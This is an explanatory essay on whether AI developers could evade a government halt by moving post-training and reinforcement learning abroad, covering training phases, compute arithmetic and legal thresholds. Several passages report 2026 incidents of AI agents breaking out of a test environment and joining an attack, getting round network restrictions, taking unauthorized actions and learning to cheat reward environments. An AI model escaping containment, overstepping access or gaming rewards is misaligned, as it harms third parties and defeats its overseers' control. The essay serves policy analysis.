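# Moving only post-training and reinforcement learning abroad during a halt on AI development

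## The training phases and the argument for moving only the later ones

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their most capable AI systems, or frontier models, in phases. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, a model learns to predict the text and other data in a very large corpus. All later training is called post-training. A growing part of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a program or a judge scores the attempts. The training software then changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

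A halt is a binding government order to stop some or all frontier training. (A company's voluntary stop is a pause.) A developer under a halt might try to continue in another country, and might move only post-training there because it has needed far less computation than pretraining. Whether that would work depends on both engineering and law. The engineering has to come first because "post-training" covers several different activities.

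### From random numbers to a working agent

A model consists of weights, a long list of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published its data, code and training logs. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 64 gigabytes, small enough to store on a laptop. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a much bigger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at any one step. Each phase of training takes in a file of weights and some data, and produces the same list of numbers with new values. Little else has to pass from one phase to the next, so it may be possible to move some phases without the others.

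Pretraining starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the software adjusts the weights toward the right prediction, trillions of times over. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text for the 32-billion-weight model. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for its largest model. The result is the base model, which the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command". A base model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages often list questions together.

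Developers then continue pretraining on selected data, a phase that many of them call midtraining. The training method is the same, but the corpus is smaller and better. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, with some worked reasoning, and then another 100 billion that included many long documents, so that the model could handle longer inputs. At the chip company Nvidia, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of material such as code repositories and build logs, plus a small share of transcripts of AI agents at work, which are rare in ordinary pretraining corpora. The result is still a base model, but it responds better to RL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which one RL recipe greatly improved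 the reasoning of a Qwen model and failed entirely on a Llama model, and it attributes the difference to midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues count midtraining as part of making the base model, which groups it with pretraining. Anyone drafting a halt on pretraining would have to decide whether to do the same.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, and the model practises predicting the answers. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that, for one compact model, scientific and mathematical reasoning made up 82.7% of the training mixture in the first stage, and examples of agents carrying out long tasks made up 68.9% by the last stage. After this phase, the model answers in a usable form. *What Broke & Why* emphasises form because RL can only improve what a scorer can grade.

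RL from human preferences comes next in many recipes. People say which of two answers they prefer, the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, and RL pushes the main model toward answers that the second model scores highly. This mostly changes the model's tone, tact and helpfulness. Ettinger and colleagues used a cheaper related method, direct preference optimization, which learns from the pairs of answers without a separate scoring model. DeepSeek needs few human annotations because its model grades answers against written rubrics. For models meant for reasoning and agent work, developers often skip preference training altogether, according to *What Broke & Why*.

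When a program can check the answers, RL doesn't need a model that predicts human preferences. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL phase in which every prompt had an unambiguous automatic test, so that no scoring model's errors could mislead the training. In this kind of RL, the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same problem. One rollout might be ten thousand tokens of working on a competition problem followed by a three-digit answer. A program marks each rollout, and the training software makes the better ones more likely. If every rollout fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem, so RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

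Reinforcement learning also gives the model very little feedback per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model in late pretraining can learn about three bits of information from every token, while a pass-or-fail mark on a whole 10,000-token rollout carries at most one bit. The essay acknowledges that a bit about the right subject may be worth much more than a bit about the wording of an old web comment. Most of the work in this phase is therefore producing rollouts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this work for Olmo 3, whose reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens a rollout. One group of chips generated the rollouts, much as it would serve customers, and another updated the weights. The updating chips spent about three quarters of their time waiting.

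Agentic training is RL on multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools such as a browser or a code editor. It requires environments, each consisting of a task, the tools and a scoring program. A coding environment might contain a copy of a real software project with a bug in it and a set of tests that pass once the bug is fixed. DeepSeek's platform for this runs hundreds of thousands of isolated practice computers at once. The company trains separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, and then has a single model, the one customers use, learn from more than ten of them.

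### Counting the work

The unit of training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb, which appears in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), is that pretraining takes about six FLOP per weight per token. For the larger Olmo 3 model:

6 × 32 billion weights × 5.5 trillion tokens ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Chips don't sustain their advertised peak speed, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a training job uses. Ettinger and colleagues processed 1,960 tokens a second on each Nvidia H100 chip, which by the same rule is about 376 trillion FLOP a second. The chip's peak is roughly 990 trillion, so utilisation was 38%. They report 41%, presumably because they count some operations that the rule leaves out.

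A chip-day is one H100 running for one day. At Olmo 3's training speed, that is about 3.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the run above should have taken about 32,500 chip-days. It actually used 512 chips for about nine and a half days and then 1,024 chips for 35 more, or about 40,700 chip-days, because crashes and restarts took time. Olmo 3 is small compared with a frontier model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If an H100 does the work of three A100s, as an analyst told the magazine, GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took 750,000 to 830,000 chip-days.

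### Three meanings of going abroad

AI work "leaving the country" can mean any of three things, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about another.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* considers whether a whole company could move abroad to escape American leverage. It argues that the company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, and that the president could easily prevent this. Carrying controlled chips out of the country counts as an export, which needs the government's permission, and the president could use emergency powers to block payments.

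A company could also keep its head office and most of its staff at home and move only a training run. It would send the weights, data and software to a data centre abroad, where people would run the job. Digital Watch's *AI development by Chinese companies shifts abroad* summarises a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to keep their access to Nvidia's best chips. Those companies were getting round an American limit on chip sales, and their own government had not told them to stop training. The case is therefore good evidence that large developers can train in other countries, but almost no evidence about whether they could do so against their own government's orders.

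In remote operation, engineers stay at home and run foreign chips over a network, so only the computation is abroad. Recent US measures on remote access concern the reverse case, in which the users are foreign. The bill printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as use of an item by a "foreign person", through a network, from a place other than the item's physical location. In July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) advised that US export rules still did not generally forbid data centres to rent out chips in this way. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access through data centres in third countries. The rule was aimed at Chinese companies, as *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported. An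 American developer operating chips in another country from an office in California is not a foreign person, so the bill's definition would not cover it, though it might cover a foreign subsidiary. But everyone giving the commands would still be in California, within easy reach of American courts.

### The argument

The case for thinking that a developer could escape a halt this way has five premises.

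1. The halt stops post-training at home.
2. Post-training needs much less computation than pretraining.
3. The developer can get the other things that post-training needs abroad.
4. Post-training adds substantial capability without new pretraining.
5. The home state cannot or will not stop the work abroad.

If all five are true, a developer could escape the halt by moving the later phases alone.

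Premise 1 gives the developer a motive to move. A halt might set its limits by the size of pretraining runs, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) finds that existing regulation relies on pretraining scale in a similar way. The wording of such a halt would let the developer legally continue RL at home, with no need to move abroad. The phases can be stopped separately, as happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some RL (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) and Anthropic later postponed a pretraining run (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

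The computation in premise 2 matters because it sets much of the relocation bar, which is the chips, networks, software, staff and time a developer must have abroad to continue a given phase. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues count about 4,000 chip-days for preference tuning and RL, and about 47,000 for everything before them. At that ratio, a developer could continue the later phases with a small fraction of its usual chips. If the two figures converge, as Transformer suggests they have begun to, moving post-training would take about as many chips as moving pretraining, which would remove this reason for singling out the later phases. The premise can also fail by degrees, because a developer with half the chips it needs can still do the work more slowly.

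Premise 3 covers what the developer needs besides computation: the base model's weights, the environments, the software that runs them, and people who know how to keep a long RL run from going wrong. Some of this looks movable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, its author grants that staff could probably go abroad, though not the money, the intellectual property or enough chips. If the developer lacks something essential and cannot rebuild it, it cannot do the training abroad, however little computation the training takes. If rebuilding takes a year, the halt delays the developer by a year.

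If premise 4 is false, the move might succeed but hardly be worth making. The developer would only have a more polished version of a model it already had, and the halt would still prevent the advances that matter most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one reason to expect larger gains when he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that RL now shows the same scaling as pretraining did, across a wide variety of tasks. But *What Broke & Why* points out that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, which suggests that the base model limits the gains at some point. The gains could also be real for a time and then stop. In that case developers could keep advancing for a while despite the halt, and an official would want to know how long.

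Premise 5 combines two claims that need different evidence. Whether a state *can* stop the work depends on its legal powers and what it can detect, while whether it *will* depends on politics. If it can and will, moving the later phases is breaking the law, with the usual consequences for the people involved. Redwood Research's case for American control rests heavily on chips, because a departing frontier company would have to move millions of them. A developer that moved only post-training might not need to ship any, if it already had enough abroad or could rent them. Redwood's points about payments and intellectual property would still apply, but American control would depend more on them than if a whole company left.

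The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But they are not really independent. Premises 2 and 4 have to be true of the same training run, and they would not be if a small amount of RL achieved little and a large amount took as much compute as pretraining. Premise 1 also makes premise 5 less likely, since a government willing to stop post-training at home takes it seriously and would probably not ignore the same work by the same company in another country.

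## Whether a halt would stop post-training at all

Premise 1 is true only if the halt covers post-training. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union do not order anyone to stop training, so the wording of a future halt is guesswork. Two useful guides are what companies chose to stop when they paused in 2026 and how existing laws define training.

### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

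In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, starting in late July according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). According to OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered RL on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then decided job by job what could restart. The post does not mention pretraining.

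On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on a search task got round its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The company again paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn reported that Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's work on preparing for self-improving AI, wrote that all inference (running a model to produce output) had stopped for the most capable models. Training restarted on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that RL and internal use of the models restarted. Stopping inference also stops RL, which cannot run without rollouts. Pretraining doesn't require the model to produce anything, so it could continue while inference is stopped.

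Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. After three incidents of its own, the company suspended "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks", according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By the start of September most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic was therefore assessing RL environments individually, which an outside regulator would find hard to do without a great deal of access.

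It makes sense that these pauses fell on RL, because during agentic training the model takes actions, sometimes with a route to the internet, whereas in pretraining it only predicts text. Nolan reported that both companies traced part of the trouble to their RL environments, where a model can learn to get a high score by cheating or doing harm. A government responding to a similar incident would probably stop RL first, and premise 1 would then be true. But the pauses left much RL running, and most of what outsiders know about their scope comes from the two companies' own accounts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

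Anthropic's next slowdown affected pretraining instead. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. No incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and that the extra time had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

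The passage announcing the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), mentions only pretraining. It does not specify whether RL on already pretrained models will be suspended or continue. One commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now use its compute for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if so public a statement were a cover for racing ahead. Neither offered evidence. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others were to follow. These moves give some reason to think that RL slowed too, though a smaller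 team could still do it.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much a stop on pretraining alone would achieve. In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days if the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate depends on a speculative model of how AI speeds up AI research, and it cannot be scaled up to a halt of several years, when developers would be working from an ageing base model. For a short halt, though, it suggests that stopping only pretraining would achieve very little, and officials who accepted it would have good reason to include RL.

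### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Parts of this plan would let a government restrict training, and they treat RL differently.

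The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a much more capable new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Anthropic will itself try a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland forecasts that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation. Lifland's forecast for a 60-to-90-day wait is a delay of about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model.

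This rule limits what a company may do with a finished model. The company couldn't use the new model to write training code for its successor or to grade the successor's rollouts. It's much less clear whether the company could do more RL on the new model. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a model with three more months of RL is still the same model or a "future" one. If it counts as the same model, a developer could obey the rule and continue RL at home.

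Amodei would also let the government block commercial releases and internal training if they presented an unacceptable risk to the public. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a related proposal to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety improves to match. Such a rule would apply in any phase of training. If a model crossed the threshold during RL, the government could block further RL, so premise 1 would be true for that model.

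The blocking power is difficult to use because somebody has to judge the model's capabilities and risks during training. Lifland supports the power but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computation companies may use for AI research and development. Such a cap would also apply to RL if it covered all research computation, and officials could enforce it by counting the computation used. Companies could still decide how to divide their allowance between pretraining and RL, so a developer under a moderate cap might keep all its RL at home and give up the next pretraining run.

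Federal legislation might not settle for the whole country whether a halt covers post-training. Amodei wants a federal bill to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A developer could then face different definitions of training in federal and California law.

### How existing laws count later training

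California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. The Act requires developers of such models to publish certain information when they release one and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require any developer to stop training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

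New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, plus a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million. That version also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the larger model was above the threshold and the distillation cost more than $5 million. This was unusual because it could cover a cheap model based on where its abilities came from. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which also deals with safety plans and incident reports.

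The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, this total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It should also include RL rollouts, since the model generates them as data for its own training. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, but this is a power over sale and use, not a power to stop a training run.

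The Commission's July 2025 guidelines answer the question that Amodei's speed limit leaves open. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and any later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model. Three more months of RL would therefore add to the old model's total training computation. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

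A threshold of one third is high. By Morrison and colleagues' count, preference tuning and RL for Olmo 3's larger reasoning model took only about 9% as many chip-days as everything before them. Another company that took the model at that point and did the same preference tuning and RL would have stayed far below the threshold. The Commission set the rule to decide who must do the paperwork for a modified model, and it may be sensible for that purpose. But if a halt used the rule to define forbidden post-training, the definition would miss nearly everything Olmo 3's developers did in the later phases.

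These laws count compute used for RL as well as pretraining, which qualifies the finding in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulation relies on the scale of pretraining. But legislators chose the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations when pretraining made up almost all training compute, so pretraining still determines whether most models exceed them.

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence development worldwide, published a draft treaty that comes closer to an actual halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. No government has adopted it. Lifland cites it as one possible model for a deal with China.

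Olmo 3, a fairly small open model from a nonprofit, is close to both limits. Its pretraining took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the draft's main limit. Its preference tuning and RL took 4,000 chip-days, which would be 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips had run as fast as in pretraining. The real figure must be lower because the chips were idle for so much of RL. GPT-4, at 750,000 chip-days or more, would be over 20 times the main limit. Premise 1 would therefore be true for any frontier developer under this treaty.

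### Why total computation is a poor measure of a small later run

Suppose a halt forbids any training that takes a model's total compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, and three developers each plan the same RL run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first has a base model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can complete the run well under the limit. The second starts from 9.9 × 10²⁵ and must stop halfway. The third has a base model that took 2 × 10²⁶, which was over the limit before the halt began, so on a strict reading it may not train that model further for any purpose. The rule treats the three runs differently because of pretraining that is already finished, even though the runs might teach the models the same things.

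Counting each run separately removes that oddity but creates a bigger gap. Each of the three runs uses one-fiftieth of 10²⁶, so all of them could proceed at home, and Premise 1 would be false for each.

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examine weaknesses of this sort in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). They describe how techniques such as fine-tuning and reusing existing models can raise a model's capability without a matching rise in the training computation that the law counts, and they recommend that lawmakers adapt the thresholds accordingly. Lawmakers could do this by keeping a cumulative total of training computation that follows the weights from owner to owner, or by giving post-training a separate, lower limit, as the draft treaty does.

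The usual objection to low limits is that they catch ordinary fine-tuning. Thousands of businesses, hospitals and universities adapt models to their own documents, and a halt that made them all apply for permission would be unpopular and hard to run. The objection is strong against some rules and weak against others. Take a company that fine-tunes DeepSeek's largest V4 model, with its 49 billion active weights, on a billion tokens of its own text:

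6 × 49 billion weights × 1 billion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about nine chip-days, roughly 340 times below the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. A separate limit at that level would not affect this company, but a cumulative one might, because it would also count pretraining. By the same rule of thumb, V4's pretraining on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cumulative ceiling of 10²⁴ would put the company over the limit before it began its own training. A separate limit for post-training looks better here, as long as it adds together successive runs on the same weights.

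The level of the limit also determines which runs a developer would have reason to move. At Olmo 3's training speed, 10²³ FLOP takes about 3,100 chip-days, or a thousand chips for three days. A halt with that limit would forbid RL runs small enough to need little hardware abroad, which is the case the relocation argument is about. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would allow runs of up to about 3.1 million chip-days at home, or 100,000 chips for a month. Developers would have reason to move only larger runs, so premise 1 would be true only for runs big enough to put premise 2 in doubt. OpenAI's summer pause was somewhat similar, since its largest RL run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

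A halt could also set its limits without counting computation. OpenAI reported in its August post that, after the Hugging Face attack, it made its new monitoring compulsory for all RL and evaluations with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is one of its own models). That rule depends on the kind of training and on how capable the model already is. A similar law would cover a small agentic run on a very strong model but not a hospital's fine-tuning of a weak one. Officials would need an agreed test of capability, but they could apply it to the existing weights before the run began, which is easier than judging a model in the middle of training. For stopping post-training specifically, this seems more promising than any single FLOP threshold.

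### Three hard cases

In **continued pretraining**, a developer trains a finished model on more general text, say another five trillion tokens, using the same method as in pretraining. For a model with 49 billion active weights, this would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the whole of Olmo 3's pretraining. If the halt defined pretraining as training from random weights, the developer could call this an update and continue. If it defined pretraining by method, as learning to predict a large general corpus, the run would be illegal. Midtraining on a few hundred billion tokens would be illegal too, unless the halt set a minimum size.

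The existing texts cover this case well. The run would be a material modification under SB 53, and the EU guidelines would add it to the same model's training compute total. It would exceed the draft treaty's limits whether officials classed it as pretraining or post-training. Anthropic's announcement of a voluntary delay concerned the pretraining of its "next model", so it is less clear whether the delay would cover a long run on more text for the current model.

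**RL on a foreign open-weight model.** An American developer could download a model such as V4 and do only the RL itself. A halt on pretraining wouldn't affect it, because it would have done none. Under a cumulative limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could spend a further 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than nine times what V4's pretraining took, before reaching the limit. The EU's one-third rule would apply at about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 100,000 chip-days at Olmo 3's training speed. The draft treaty's limit on post-training would apply at about a thirtieth of that compute. It also works without knowing how the original developer trained the model, which is useful because DeepSeek published its figures but other companies may not.

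A company would also have less reason to move abroad in this case. If a halt stopped it from training its own models further but left it free to train other people's, its RL staff could keep working at home on a foreign base model. Whether that would satisfy the company depends on how far the foreign model lags behind its own.

**Safety fine-tuning during a halt.** If a model already in public use turned out to give dangerous help with cyberattacks, a total ban on changing weights would stop its developer from training it to refuse. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have had their safety training, so a ban could also freeze them in a worse state than finished models. OpenAI made room for safety work during its own slowdown by putting safety and alignment jobs first in the queue when it moved research into more secure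 environments.

An exemption for safety training would be hard to police, because safety training uses the same methods as capability training. OpenAI describes applying its alignment techniques at more stages of its RL runs, with scoring models that penalise unsafe behaviour across many tasks. The same rollouts in such a run can make a model both more honest and better at coding. A limit on the size of exempt runs would help, since teaching a model to refuse certain requests usually takes little computation, but it would also admit small runs meant to add capability. Officials could instead require the developer to apply in advance and to test the model for new capabilities afterwards. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants in every frontier company would be well placed to check. A developer could then make urgent safety fixes at home, but would need an official's approval for a large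 RL run presented as safety work.

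## How much computation post-training takes

Premise 2 was true of Olmo 3, but several companies have since reported far more RL than that model received. The answer also depends on how computation is measured, because an RL run occupies more chips than you would expect from its FLOP count.

### What a rollout costs

The rule of six FLOP per weight per token comes from two steps. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. To learn from the prediction, it works back through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more.

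In RL the model also has to write the text that it learns from. Writing a token takes two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes the usual six:

RL computation ≈ (2 × weights × tokens generated) + (6 × weights × tokens trained on)

Mixture-of-experts models such as V4 use only some of their weights for each token, and both formulas count only those active weights, of which V4 has 49 billion.

A developer that trains on every token the model writes uses eight FLOP per weight per token. Many developers train on fewer tokens, because the software can discard any group of rollouts that all got the same score. The formula is a low estimate for agentic training, because an agent also has to read web pages, error messages and test results, and in very long rollouts, relating each token to all the earlier ones takes a lot of computation.

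Dividing the RL formula by the pretraining formula gives the RL share, the computation spent on RL divided by the computation spent on pretraining the same model. The number of weights cancels out. If the developer trains on everything the model writes:

RL share ≈ (8 × tokens generated) ÷ (6 × pretraining tokens)

RL on V4 would match its 33 trillion tokens of pretraining once the model had written about 25 trillion.

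How many tokens a run generates depends on the number of rollouts and their length. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of rollouts as the product of the problems in each batch, the rollouts per problem and the number of weight updates. A hypothetical run on V4 with 1,000 problems per batch, 16 rollouts per problem and 1,000 updates would generate 16 million rollouts. If each is 30,000 tokens long, the run takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, an RL share of 2%. The share rises to 19% at 300,000 tokens per rollout and 65% at a million. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered a million tokens per rollout a reasonable guess for tasks at the edge of a frontier model's ability.

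The number of rollouts is the same in all three cases, so a developer that moves from competition mathematics to long agentic tasks can multiply its RL computation without training on more problems. This move is well under way. Cursor, the company behind a popular AI code editor, mentions rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens in its post *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

Nobody knows in advance exactly how much computation such a run will take. Cheng and colleagues budgeted in rollouts because they could not reliably predict how many tokens a model would write during training. They also found that, with a fixed set of problems, a larger compute budget justified more attempts at each problem only up to a point. On their easier problems, 512 attempts did as well as anything up to 2,048, and on harder ones the benefit stopped sooner. Their models had only four to eight billion weights, so the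 numbers may not carry over to frontier models. There is probably still a limit for those models, because a developer that wants to use ten times more computation for RL will usually need new problems. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and kept making harder ones during the run because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones.

### What developers have disclosed

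DeepSeek has published the most useful series of figures. Its December 2024 report on V3 gave about 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as much. RL for R1, the reasoning model built on V3, took roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of V3's pretraining. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek put its post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. The ratio had grown at least fiftyfold in a year but was still fairly small. These ratios compare chip time or cost, not FLOP, so they include the time that chips spend waiting.

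OpenAI has given only relative figures for RL computation. When it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart of test scores against RL computation with no numbers on the computation axis. In April 2025 it reported that o3 had taken about ten times as much RL computation as o1. If o1's share was, for example, 1%, o3's was around 10%.

In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with RL at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. This was the first such announcement from a frontier developer. The company did not give a FLOP figure for either stage, and it is unclear whether it compared operations or chip time.

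In February 2026 Cursor released Composer 1.5, a coding model made by continuing RL on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, with 20 times more RL computation. The marketing firm Digital Applied reported that post-training had taken more computation than pretraining the base model. Nobody outside the company knows how large the base model was, so we can't use this comparison to work out how much computation post-training took.

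More is known about Composer 2.5, from May 2026. It starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot and a further-trained version of Kimi K2. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the model's total computation to Cursor's additional training and RL. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* divides the other 15% equally between K2 and K2.5. Cursor therefore used 5.7 times as much computation on the model as Moonshot had. The RL share is lower than this ratio because Cursor's part includes continued pretraining on code, and the company has not published the split. But RL would need to be only 18% of Cursor's part to equal all of Moonshot's computation, so the RL share is probably above 100%.

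Moonshot's figures allow a rough estimate of how much computation Cursor used. Moonshot pretrained K2, which has 32 billion active weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is 7.5% of the total, Cursor's part was about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is large in absolute terms and some 30 times what Olmo 3's pretraining took.

The share is so high partly because the base model took little computation to pretrain. Cursor started with a free model from a company with much less computation than the American leaders, then used a lot of computation to train it further. A company that had pretrained its own, larger model could do the same RL and report a much lower share. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total computation. Unless RL grows as fast as pretraining, the RL share will probably fall even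 as the amount of RL goes up.

The newest disclosure, from Anthropic, gives a total with no breakdown. On 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that these include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* a later clarification that the total includes RL.

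So RL on those models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its share of the total was. That ceiling is more useful for judging relocation than another percentage would be. It also affects premise 1, because a halt on training above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws, would not have stopped most of this year's Claude models, so their developer would have had no reason to take them abroad. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

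### What outsiders estimate

Outside estimates are mostly lower and older than the companies' headline disclosures. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis judged in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that laboratories still generally used little computation for RL compared with pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel, also of SemiAnalysis, put post-training at around 5% of pretraining computation for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch (*RL Environments and RL for Science*). They believed that Google had since increased post-training computation for Gemini 3, but still used little compared with other laboratories. Epoch AI describes RL as a small fraction of total training cost in the early days of o1 and o3 (*How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, 2026).

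These estimates fit DeepSeek's figures well. Together they are good evidence that, for most large models up to the end of 2025, RL took between 1% and 10% as much computation as pretraining, with Grok 4 as the likely exception. They are much weaker evidence about the flagship models of late 2026, which came out after the estimates were made and after every leading company had spent a year trying to scale up RL.

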